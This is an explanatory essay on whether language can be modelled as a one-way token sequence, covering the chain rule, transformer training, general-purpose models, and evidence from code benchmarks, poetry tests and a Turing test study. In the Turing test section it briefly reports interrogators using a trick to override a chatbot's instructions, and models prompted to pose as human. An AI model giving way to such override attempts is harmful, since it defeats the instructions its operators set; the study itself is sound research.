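# Can language be modelled as a one-way sequence of tokens? The case for it and what it leaves out

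## What does it mean to model language as a one-way sequence of tokens?

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening words of a sentence, it estimates how likely each possible next word is. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters by training the network on enormous collections of text.

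Almost all of these models treat text as a sequence of units from a fixed list and predict each unit from the ones before it. Engineers call such a model autoregressive, or one-way, because a prediction can use earlier units but never later ones. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes autoregressive models as the most common kind in use today. The main argument for this design is that a single model can produce computer code, verse and conversation. Critics doubt that a sequence of units read in one direction is enough to describe language.

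### Tokens and strings

A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in models that handle other media, a short slice of sound, image or action represented by a code number. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12 words of the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, including three in "Trägheit" (inertia). Every token a model can read or write belongs to a finite vocabulary, which had 51,200 entries in the experimental models that Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained in *Dual-Objective Language Models*.

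A string is a finite sequence of tokens. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses the formal definition of a language model, which is a probability distribution over complete strings. Every possible string has a probability, and the probabilities add up to one.

Nobody can write out that list, since there are infinitely many strings. Next-token prediction is a practical way around this. The probability of a prefix, meaning any opening stretch of text, is the combined probability of all the complete strings that begin with it. The probability that a particular token comes next is the probability of the prefix with that token added, divided by the probability of the original prefix. If strings beginning with "dogs" have a combined probability of 0.5, and strings beginning with "dogs bark" have 0.4, then "bark" follows "dogs" with probability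 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

### The chain rule

Multiplying the next-token probabilities together gives back the probability of the whole string. This is the chain rule of probability:

p(x_1 … x_T) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_T | x_1 … x_{T−1})

The probability p(x_1 … x_T) is the product over t of p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}), where x_1 is the first token, x_T is the last, and the bar means "given". Strictly, the product needs one more factor, the probability that the text stops after x_T. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023) include this factor in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* by adding an end-of-sequence symbol, and they complain that many authors leave it out.

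The rule is exact and holds for any order of the parts, as long as each factor is conditioned on every part already used. For example, suppose a language has only three sentences, "dogs bark" with probability 0.4, "dogs sleep" with probability 0.1 and "cats sleep" with probability 0.5.

| Sentence | Left to right | Right to left | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs bark | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |
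| dogs sleep | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.6 × 1/6 | 0.1 |
| cats sleep | 0.5 × 1 | 0.6 × 5/6 | 0.5 |

From left to right, we first see "dogs" in half of all sentences, and then "bark" in 80% of those. From right to left, we first see "bark" in 40% of sentences, and the word before it is always "dogs" because only dogs bark in this language. We first see "sleep" in the other 60%, and the word before it is "dogs" in one sixth of those.

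The individual factors differ between the two directions because the uncertainty is divided differently between the words. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If we read a sentence in this language forward, the first word has 1.00 bit of uncertainty and the second has 0.36. If we read it backward, the last word has 0.97 bits and the one before it has 0.39. The total is 1.36 bits in both directions.

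Next-symbol prediction goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) describes a message source that picks one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the symbols already chosen. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, giving the correct letter after each mistake. The guesser got 89 of 129 letters right on the first try, and most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables. Shannon also pointed out that the uncertainty of a language, measured over runs of letters of any fixed length, is the same forwards and backwards. A test agreed fairly well with this. On samples of 101 letters, the first guess was right 70 times going forward and 66 times in reverse, although the reverse task felt much harder.

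Cotterell and colleagues note that every valid distribution over finite strings can be factorised left to right into next-token probabilities. However, a set of next-token probabilities does not always define a distribution over finite strings. In their example, a coin's first toss is fair. If it lands heads, every later toss is also heads. If it lands tails, each later toss either repeats tails or ends the sequence, with equal probability. The probabilities at each step are valid, but the endless run of heads has probability one half, so the probabilities of the finite strings add up to only one half.

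There is a larger gap between the true probabilities and the ones a network learns. The equality in the table holds because every factor is correct. A trained network only estimates the factors, and one direction may be harder to learn or use than another, so the drawbacks of one-way reading and writing matter in practice.

### How a model learns to predict

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a large body of text, mostly from the web. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next.

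Jurafsky and Martin illustrate prediction with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four candidates, with these probabilities: "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. A probability of 1 for the correct token would give a loss of zero. Training averages the loss over all positions, adjusts the parameters to lower it, and repeats. The network always receives the true earlier tokens as context, regardless of what it predicted for them, a practice called teacher forcing.

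This loss follows from the chain rule. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses along a string add up to the negative logarithm of the whole string's probability. For "dogs bark", the losses at the two steps are 0.693 and 0.223, which add up to 0.916, or −ln 0.4. Lowering the next-token loss is the same as raising the probability of the training text, which is how Samuel and Charpentier define the goal of training.

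The network is nearly always a transformer, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, recomputes each token's internal representation as a weighted sum of the representations of the tokens around it, with weights determined by a score for each pair of tokens. The computation runs for all positions at once, which makes training fast. But at the fourth position the network must predict the fifth token, and if it had access to that token, it would learn to copy it.

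The causal mask prevents the network from using later tokens when it makes a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) describes setting the score for every later position to minus infinity before the scores become weights, which makes those weights exactly zero. At the word "and" in "So long and thanks for", the network can use only "So", "long" and "and". A single pass over a text therefore yields a valid training prediction at every position.

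Engineers can switch off the causal mask. Samuel and Charpentier trained single transformers in two modes, keeping the same parameters and changing only the input and the mask. In one mode, the network read ordinary text with the causal mask on. In the other, it read text with some tokens blanked out and the mask off, so it could fill each blank using the words on both sides. One-way reading is therefore a choice about how to use a transformer, not something the architecture requires.

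### How a model writes

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the probabilities can be used to score an existing sentence or to produce a new one. To produce text, the network takes the text so far and outputs a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until it picks a special end token. Training can handle all positions in parallel because the text already exists, but generation has to go one token at a time, and each pick becomes fixed context for every later prediction.

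Choosing a token from these probabilities is a separate step. Always taking the most probable token gives generic and often repetitive text, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities can give incoherent text, because there are so many unlikely tokens that one is drawn often enough to spoil sentences. A common compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature above one flattens the distribution, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

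### What post-training changes

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, which is not always what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This would be a reasonable continuation if the first request were part of a list of exercises.

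Post-training, the further training that follows, deals with such failures. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss but counting only the response tokens. They then adjust it towards responses that people or other models judged better than an alternative. Finally, they reward it for correct answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. The model still writes in the same loop. According to Jurafsky and Martin, even an agent, a model that can act by calling other programs, works through token prediction, with actions such as a web search added to what it can write.

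The distribution that a model approximates changes during training, however. After pretraining, the model's probabilities approximate a body of text that people wrote and put online. After training on preferences and rewards, they also reflect what the judges liked and what the checking programs accepted. A claim about how well a model matches human language may therefore be true at only one of these stages.

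### Four assumptions in one

The phrase "one-way sequence of tokens" contains four assumptions, and each of them can fail while the others stand.

Direction is one part of modelling language as a one-way sequence of tokens, and diffusion language models drop it while keeping the rest. The models that Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* start from a string of blanks and fill in the positions in any order, over several passes. They still use a vocabulary of tokens and a single string. So if direction is the flaw in the design, it can be fixed without changing the rest.

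Another assumption is that language comes in discrete tokens. Print more or less does, but a voice is a continuous change in air pressure. Shannon separated discrete sources, such as telegraph text, from continuous ones, such as telephone speech. Sampling speech and rounding each sample to one of a fixed set of values makes it discrete. A token model of speech depends on a step like this and has no access to whatever the rounding discards. A model could drop this assumption and still be one-way, by processing the continuous signal forward through time.

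The design also assumes a single stream, one item after another. Some of the messages Shannon lists do not have this form. Colour television needs three signals at the same time, and a broadcast adds sound. Face-to-face talk is similar, since two people can speak at once while their hands and faces move. To put all of this in one sequence, an engineer has to choose an order for events that happen at the same time.

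The last assumption is that a record of the words is enough, without the situation in which people used them. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which someone asks for "the box" in a room with two boxes, and the listener asks which one. A transcript would include both remarks but not the boxes. Shannon deliberately set such things aside, calling the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". That was sound for a telegraph company, because the people at either end of the wire could supply the meaning, but a model that learns from text alone has only the messages.

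Of the items in this list, the chain rule bears only on direction. It guarantees that reading a string over a finite vocabulary from one end loses no information, but it doesn't justify turning language into such a string.

### Three senses of "adequate"

People who disagree about whether this design is adequate often mean different things by "adequate". In one sense, a model is adequate if it can represent the data, meaning that some set of next-token probabilities reproduces the distribution of the strings. The chain rule guarantees that such a set exists for any distribution over finite strings. It does not guarantee that a transformer of a given size can represent those probabilities, or that training will find them.

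A model can also be adequate for performing tasks, such as writing a program that runs or a translation that a reader accepts. Tests determine whether it is, and their results can differ from the answer to whether the model represents language adequately. Lowering the temperature moves the output away from the distribution that training fitted to the data, yet Jurafsky and Martin report that people rate text made from the more probable words as more accurate and coherent, if duller. Preference training similarly departs from that distribution, on a larger scale, to produce text that people prefer.

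A third, more demanding standard is to capture how speakers plan and understand utterances and adjust to one another while talking. The right-to-left column of the table represents the three-sentence language perfectly, but nobody speaks by choosing the last word first. The left-to-right column has the same totals, so its accuracy is no better evidence of how people speak. We have to observe people to learn whether they build sentences in anything like that way.

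## Why was one model expected to handle every kind of text?

The chain rule shows that a model can read a string from one end without losing information, but it gives no reason to expect one network to translate, answer questions and write programs. In the mid-2010s researchers usually built a separate system for each job. A few papers published between 2018 and 2020 developed the case for a single general model.

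### Separate systems for separate tasks

The specialised systems differed in what they could produce. A translation system turned a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. Many question-answering systems could only copy an answer from the passage supplied with the question. Restaurant-booking software tracked a conversation by filling in a fixed list of fields, such as food, date and time. A sentiment classifier picked "positive" or "negative". More data could not make one of these systems do another's task; a network that can only copy from a passage, for example, cannot translate.

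McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, argued that general models would not emerge from work on one dataset and one metric at a time. They chose ten tasks, including those above and writing database queries from English questions, and put every example into the same form, with a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?", the context is the English sentence and the answer is the German one.

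Because the question described the task, one network could train on all ten datasets, and no part of it was reserved for any single task. German words appeared in the sampled answers only when the question asked for a translation. As the researchers had hoped, the network also classified reviews almost as well when they replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry".

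Training one network on all ten tasks made it worse at some of them. Its score on BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation overlaps with human ones, was 25.5 when it trained on translation alone and 16.1 when it trained on all ten. Its accuracy on database queries fell from 72.6% to 62.0%. Scores on two tasks improved, rising from 15.6 to 28.0 for extracting stated facts from text, including kinds of facts absent from training, and from 75.2 to 75.8 for working out who did what to whom in a sentence.

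### From ten datasets to the web

The following year, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They agreed that words could specify a task, but doubted that enough datasets could be built by hand. Learning systems typically need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise. When the aim is to generalise across tasks, each task counts as one example, and the two most ambitious projects had collected only 10 and 17 tasks.

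Their alternative was to use examples that people had already written for other reasons. Their training text included a news report that quotes a politician's French and then gives the English, and a man's complaint that "perfume" sounds better in French as "parfum". To predict the words after "which translates as" in the news report, a model needs to produce a translation or something close to one.

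In formal terms, a system for one task estimates the probability of an output given an input, p(output | input). A system for many tasks must also condition on the task, so it estimates p(output | input, task). The task, input and output can all be written as text and joined into one string, such as an instruction to translate into French, then the English, then the French. Because the output comes at the end of the string, its probability is a product of next-token probabilities, which a language model already estimates.

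### The shared minimum

Radford and colleagues also argued that the supervised loss and the language-modelling loss have the same global minimum, because the supervised loss is the language-modelling loss evaluated on only the output tokens rather than on every token in the sequence.

The language-modelling loss is a sum with one term for each position. Averaged over the data, each term is smallest when the model's probabilities at that position match the true probabilities. A model that matches them everywhere therefore minimises every term, including those for the outputs. The reverse does not hold, since a model can predict the outputs perfectly and everything else badly.

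Suppose half the strings in a tiny corpus are "sea = mer" and half are "sky = ciel", and the vocabulary has eight words. We can compare three models that all predict the equals sign with probability 1.

| What the model has learned | Loss on the English word | Loss on the French word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common words of both languages and the translations | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| The common words of both languages, but not the translations | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
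| Only the translations | 2.079 | 0 | 2.079 |

The French column is the supervised loss and the total is the language-modelling loss. The model in the top row is best on both, as the argument requires. But if a network has room for only one of the two regularities, the model that cannot translate has a lower total than the one that translates perfectly. The guarantee from the shared minimum applies only to a model that has enough capacity and is trained to the very end, and real networks meet neither condition. The problem is worse on web text, where translations make up a tiny fraction of the tokens. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), lists this among its method's limits, noting that the loss weights every token equally, regardless of importance.

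Radford and colleagues called their own setting "slightly toy". In preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models learned several tasks in this way, though much more slowly than with supervised training. The strings in this setting also spelled out the task, which most web pages don't do. They speculated that a model with enough capacity would begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, because doing so improves its predictions.

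### What larger models added

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on about 8 million web pages, with no further training for any task. To get a translation, the researchers gave it sentences paired with their translations, each pair joined by an equals sign, then a new sentence and another equals sign. It scored 5 BLEU from English into French and 11.5 from French into English, where the best system that learned without paired translations scored 33.5. It was surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all, because the researchers had deliberately removed non-English pages, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text.

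The model also summarized poorly. To prompt a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long, didn't read") after an article. The resulting summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human-written ones, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the cue the score dropped to 15.0, so the cue did prompt the model to summarize. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, which announced the model, called these abilities "rudimentary".

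Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google (2019) kept writing tasks as text but went back to supervised training. Their model T5, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, takes text in and produces text out for every task, with a short prefix naming the task. To classify a text, it writes a one-word label, and to rate similarity between 1 and 5, it writes a string such as "2.6". T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time. In the standard setup, it first learned to fill in gaps in web text and then trained separately on labelled examples of each task.

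GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, returned to training on web text alone. Brown and colleagues tested it without changing its parameters, giving it only an instruction, one example in the prompt, or as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. Its BLEU score for translating French into English was 21.2 with only the instruction, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with many. The best supervised result they could find was 35.0, although they suspected that stronger systems existed. GPT-3 trailed the best supervised results from English into French, by 32.6 to 45.6, and from English into Romanian, by 21.0 to 38.5. Its training text was 93% English, and it was much better at writing English than other languages.

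The same sentence shows how the description of the task moved from the design of the system into its input.

| System | What the network receives | How it learned to translate |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised translator | That is good. | Pairs of English and German sentences |
| Decathlon network | Question: What is the translation from English to German? Context: That is good. | The same kind of pairs, mixed with nine other tasks |
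| T5 | translate English to German: That is good. | Gap-filling on web text, then pairs |
| GPT-3, with one example | Translate English to German. Thank you. = Danke. That is good. = | Whatever translations its web text contained |

A specialised translation model only translates, so its input doesn't need to specify the task. A prompt for a general model like GPT-2 does, and an example often specifies the task better than an instruction. In one test, the model has to predict the final word of a passage. Most of GPT-2's mistakes were words that could sensibly come next but could not end the sentence. GPT-3 got 76.2% right without examples and 86.4% when the prompt included examples in a fill-in-the-blank format.

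It is less clear what a model does with the examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining, and thought the answer varied by task. The ability to translate has to come from pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs cannot teach a model French. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. Documents tend to stick to one subject, so inferring the subject from the opening helps a model predict the rest.

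For instance, suppose that 1% of the documents that begin with an English word and an equals sign are French word lists, and that "sea =" is always followed by "mer" in those lists but only once in a thousand times elsewhere. After the example "sea = mer", the probability that the document is a French list rises from 1% to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 91%. On this account, the model learned its French in training, and the prompt only makes French the likely continuation.

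### What the data have to contain

The shared minimum constrains a model's predictions only after prefixes that occur in the data. If no training string contains a computer program, every way of continuing a program gives the same training loss, so the argument is no reason to expect a good continuation.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested this case with models trained on English text from before 1931. They paired each with a model of the same architecture trained on the web. They showed both some example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a standard test. The models trained on old text did far worse. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example, such as turning a simple cipher's encoder into its decoder by replacing a plus sign with a minus. Larger models did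 better, but the improvement was slow.

Some later writing had slipped into the old text, since the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, could describe Franklin Roosevelt's laws of the 1930s. Such leaks could only have helped with Python, which makes the weak result there more convincing. On basic language understanding and numeracy, the same model came close to its modern counterpart. Since the two had the same architecture and objective, the large gap in programming has to come from the data. Raffel and colleagues had similarly cleaned the web text for T5 by throwing out every page with a curly bracket, which removes a great deal of code.

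Language that nobody writes down is a harder case, because collecting more web text does not supply it. A text model can learn about a tone of voice or a well-timed interruption only if someone described it in writing. Block's *Dessa*, a speech model, is trained on recorded conversation with no text, on the grounds that transcription loses this information.

### One architecture, one trained model, one objective

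"One model for every kind of text" can mean one architecture (the design of a network, such as the transformer), one trained model (a particular set of parameter values) or one objective (the quantity that training reduces). People often quote a result about one of these as if it covered the others.

OpenAI's *Image GPT* (2020) used the same kind of transformer as the company's language models, trained on sequences of pixels instead of text. It could complete images, but it was a separate model with its own parameters and could not write text, just as the text model could not draw. In its standard setup, T5 used one architecture and one form of loss for all tasks, but ended up with different parameters for each. The Decathlon network was a single trained model, though its design was elaborate and it depended on labelled answers. The boldest claim was for GPT-3, which used one architecture,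 one set of parameters and one objective for everything.

The argument from the shared minimum is about the training objective and doesn't favour any architecture, so the transformer's advantages have to be argued separately. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, both transformers and an older kind of recurrent network learned from examples in a prompt.

Brown and colleagues themselves doubted that one objective would be enough. They thought a useful assistant might be better understood as taking actions towards a goal than as making predictions, and they expected scaling pure prediction to run into limits. They suggested learning the objective from people and training with rewards, among other remedies, and both are now ordinary parts of post-training. A current assistant that writes a working program and then a sonnet is therefore good evidence that one architecture and one set of parameters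 can do both, but weaker evidence that next-token prediction would have been enough, because the assistant has also trained on other objectives.

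## How good is the evidence from code, poetry and dialogue?

One trained model can now write a program, a sonnet and a reply to a customer, and researchers have to evaluate each differently. They can test the program by running it, but only readers can judge the poem, and evaluating a conversation requires someone to talk with the model.

### Code and the length of tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure of AI skill at software work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays professionals to complete tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's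 horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times shorter than a person's time.

Newer models became too capable for these tasks to measure well, and in May 2026 METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.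 Forty hours is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon, or a little over four doublings. At that rate, they would take about 15 months, which is the time between the GPT-5 measurement and the update.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. METR's analysis treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as the task's exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for error in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if all the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. The times are least reliable for long tasks. In the suite METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 long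 tasks had times from people who completed them, and the rest had estimates.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

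### Proofs about real software

Machine-checked proofs do not depend on human timings or opinions. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows. This work has historically taken experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

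The proofs extend fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. At a billion inputs a second, a century of fuzz testing would cover about 3 × 10^18 inputs, but there are more than 10^240 possible inputs of 100 bytes, and a proof covers all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

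The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and it does not cover whether the output is correct. An image library that turned every photograph into a grey square could satisfy the theorem as long as it never crashed. Still, the result did not depend on a lenient judge. It is about the best evidence there is that a language model writing one token after another is adequate, in the sense of being able to do a task.

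### Where checking is harder

METR calls its own tasks "cleaner" than paid work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

The November update included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, although the two models in the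 title lead its index of AI capability.

Some internal data from AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, so the comparison casts more doubt on the extrapolations than on METR.

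According to Newsroom America, one reason for the uneven results is that training with rewards is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

METR also combines each model with a scaffold, a program that lets the model use tools while it works. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. In a typical long task, the agent fixes one fault in a complex system and only then discovers the next. A one-way model can improve a program by writing commands that change its files, even though it cannot take back a token.

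### Poetry and its readers

A poem can't be tested by running it, as code can, so researchers have asked readers two different questions, who wrote the poem and how good it is.

Porter and Machery (2024) had 230 people read five poems by people and five by an AI model, in an experiment that *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) later reanalysed. The participants rated each poem on fourteen qualities, using a seven-point scale, and then said whether a person or a machine had written it. They rated the AI poems higher. Porter and Machery's readers also judged AI poems to be human more often than poems by famous poets.

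In a later blind test, readers could not reliably tell a model's poems from human ones. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes the test, which followed a workshop with a model writing under the name Naomi Efron. The readers, 32 humanities students and 18 graduates, each read three human poems and three by the model, without being told how many were by each. They labelled the human poems as human 54% of the time and the model's poems as human 52% of the time. Overall, they were right in 153 of 300 judgments, or 51%.

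Readers with more background did no better. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) used 16 raters who knew English poetry. They correctly identified 45% of AI poems and 42.5% of human ones, so they judged a higher share of AI poems than of human poems to be human. That gap could be chance, since only 80 judgments were of human poems. The researchers conclude that AI has reached complete stylistic balance with human poets, which goes further than their data, because raters who cannot tell the poems apart may be missing real differences.

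*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reviews a 2018 test of Deepspeare, an early poetry program. About a thousand online workers tried to tell its poems from human ones and were right 53% of the time, close to guessing. An expert judge found the program's poems better at rhyme and metre but the human ones better in emotion and readability. Since ordinary readers could barely identify the poems of a program tested two years before GPT-3, their failure to spot a machine's poem is weak evidence that the poem is good.

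### What a preference for a poem does not show

Readers' ratings of a poem are also linked to their guesses about who wrote it. Chen and colleagues found that, for both AI and human poems, each extra point in a reader's rating went with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance that the reader would call the poem human. Porter and Machery proposed that readers take their enjoyment as a sign of a human author. Readers may also enjoy a poem more because they already believe a person wrote it, and Chen and colleagues' data cannot fully separate these explanations. Either way, a high rating and a "human" verdict are not independent evidence.

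Readers in these tests also judge poems one at a time. Suppose a model could write only one sonnet, but a much-admired one. Each reader would see the sonnet once, rate it highly and probably think a human wrote it. The model would still be useless as a model of poetry, because it would give zero probability to every other poem. The same 2025 review cites research from 2024 that compared whole collections and found AI poems less varied than human ones in several respects, including rhyme and meaning. Selecting poems can hide this lack of variety. *Creating a digital poet* used 18 of the model's poems, chosen partly to avoid near-duplicates.

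Readers' preference for a poem also doesn't show how the model wrote it, such as whether it planned a rhyme in advance. People who read a poem on a screen may miss the effects of its sound or layout.

### How a conversation becomes one string

A program or a poem is already text with a single author, but a conversation has at least two, so developers need a way to write it as one sequence. They use role markers, special tokens that show where each message begins and ends and whose it is. There are usually three roles: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person typing, and assistant for the model.

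Suppose a library sets up an assistant with the instruction "Answer in one sentence", and a visitor types "Are you open on Sunday?" The software turns this into a single string, which consists of these pieces in order:

1. a marker that opens the system message, the words "Answer in one sentence", and a marker that ends the message;
2. a marker that opens the user's turn, the words "Are you open on Sunday?", and the end marker again;
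3. a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The model continues the string from there. It may write "Yes, from ten to four" and then the end marker. The software then stops the model and shows the answer. If the visitor writes again, the software adds the new message, with its markers, to the end of the string, and the model receives the whole conversation as context.

The network's input identifies each message as the visitor's or the model's only by the marker before it. The chain rule applies to every token in the string, including the visitor's. If the software ignored the end marker, the model could continue and write the visitor's next question. Post-training makes this less likely because it trains the model only on the assistant's messages.

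Tool use fits into the same format, with markers around each request and each result. So does the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, in a marked section that the software may hide from the user.

### The three-party Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes a test of imitation if a human judge cannot reliably tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the version most people regard as standard. An interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time and decide which was the person. They ran the experiment with 126 undergraduates, then replicated it with 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. They analysed 1,023 games.

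Some models got only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
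| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

A result near 50% could mean that the machine was convincing or that the interrogators were guessing. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human well under half the time, so they could recognise a weak machine. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is stronger evidence that a machine was convincing, because interrogators chose it over a real person in almost three games out of four. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators detected the machine more than 90% of the time.

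The interrogators mostly made small talk, and the most common reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they made strange remarks or tried a typical trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Witnesses who didn't know something were often human, so a model trained on a lot of text has to avoid showing too much knowledge if it is to pass as a person. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, not its intelligence directly.

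The design also removed most of what separates talking from typing. Players could not hear each other, and each could send only one message at a time. A typical game had 8 messages in 4.2 minutes, too few to reveal failures that appear in long conversations. The experimenters' software set the timing of the machine's replies. It delayed each reply by 1 second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character in it, 0.03 seconds for each character of the previous message, and a random pause. A 30-character reply to a 50-character question would take about 11.5 seconds plus the random pause. The models had access to the time only through timestamps that the software wrote into the system message.

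### What the versatility proves

The Turing test results directly support the idea that words in the prompt can specify a task. Adding a persona to GPT-4.5's prompt, with no change to its parameters, raised its success rate from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen suggest that such models may seem so capable of passing as human because prompts can adapt them so easily.

It is less clear how much the one-way design contributed to skill at code and conversation. Much of the skill at code comes from training with rewards from automatic checks, and conversation depends on role markers and on training that teaches the model to stop. Defenders of the design can point out that none of these additions needed a new kind of network, since role markers, search results and hidden reasoning were all added to the same sequence as more tokens. Critics can answer that engineers had to write the situation into that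 sequence by hand, including who is speaking and what time it is. Both points can be true.

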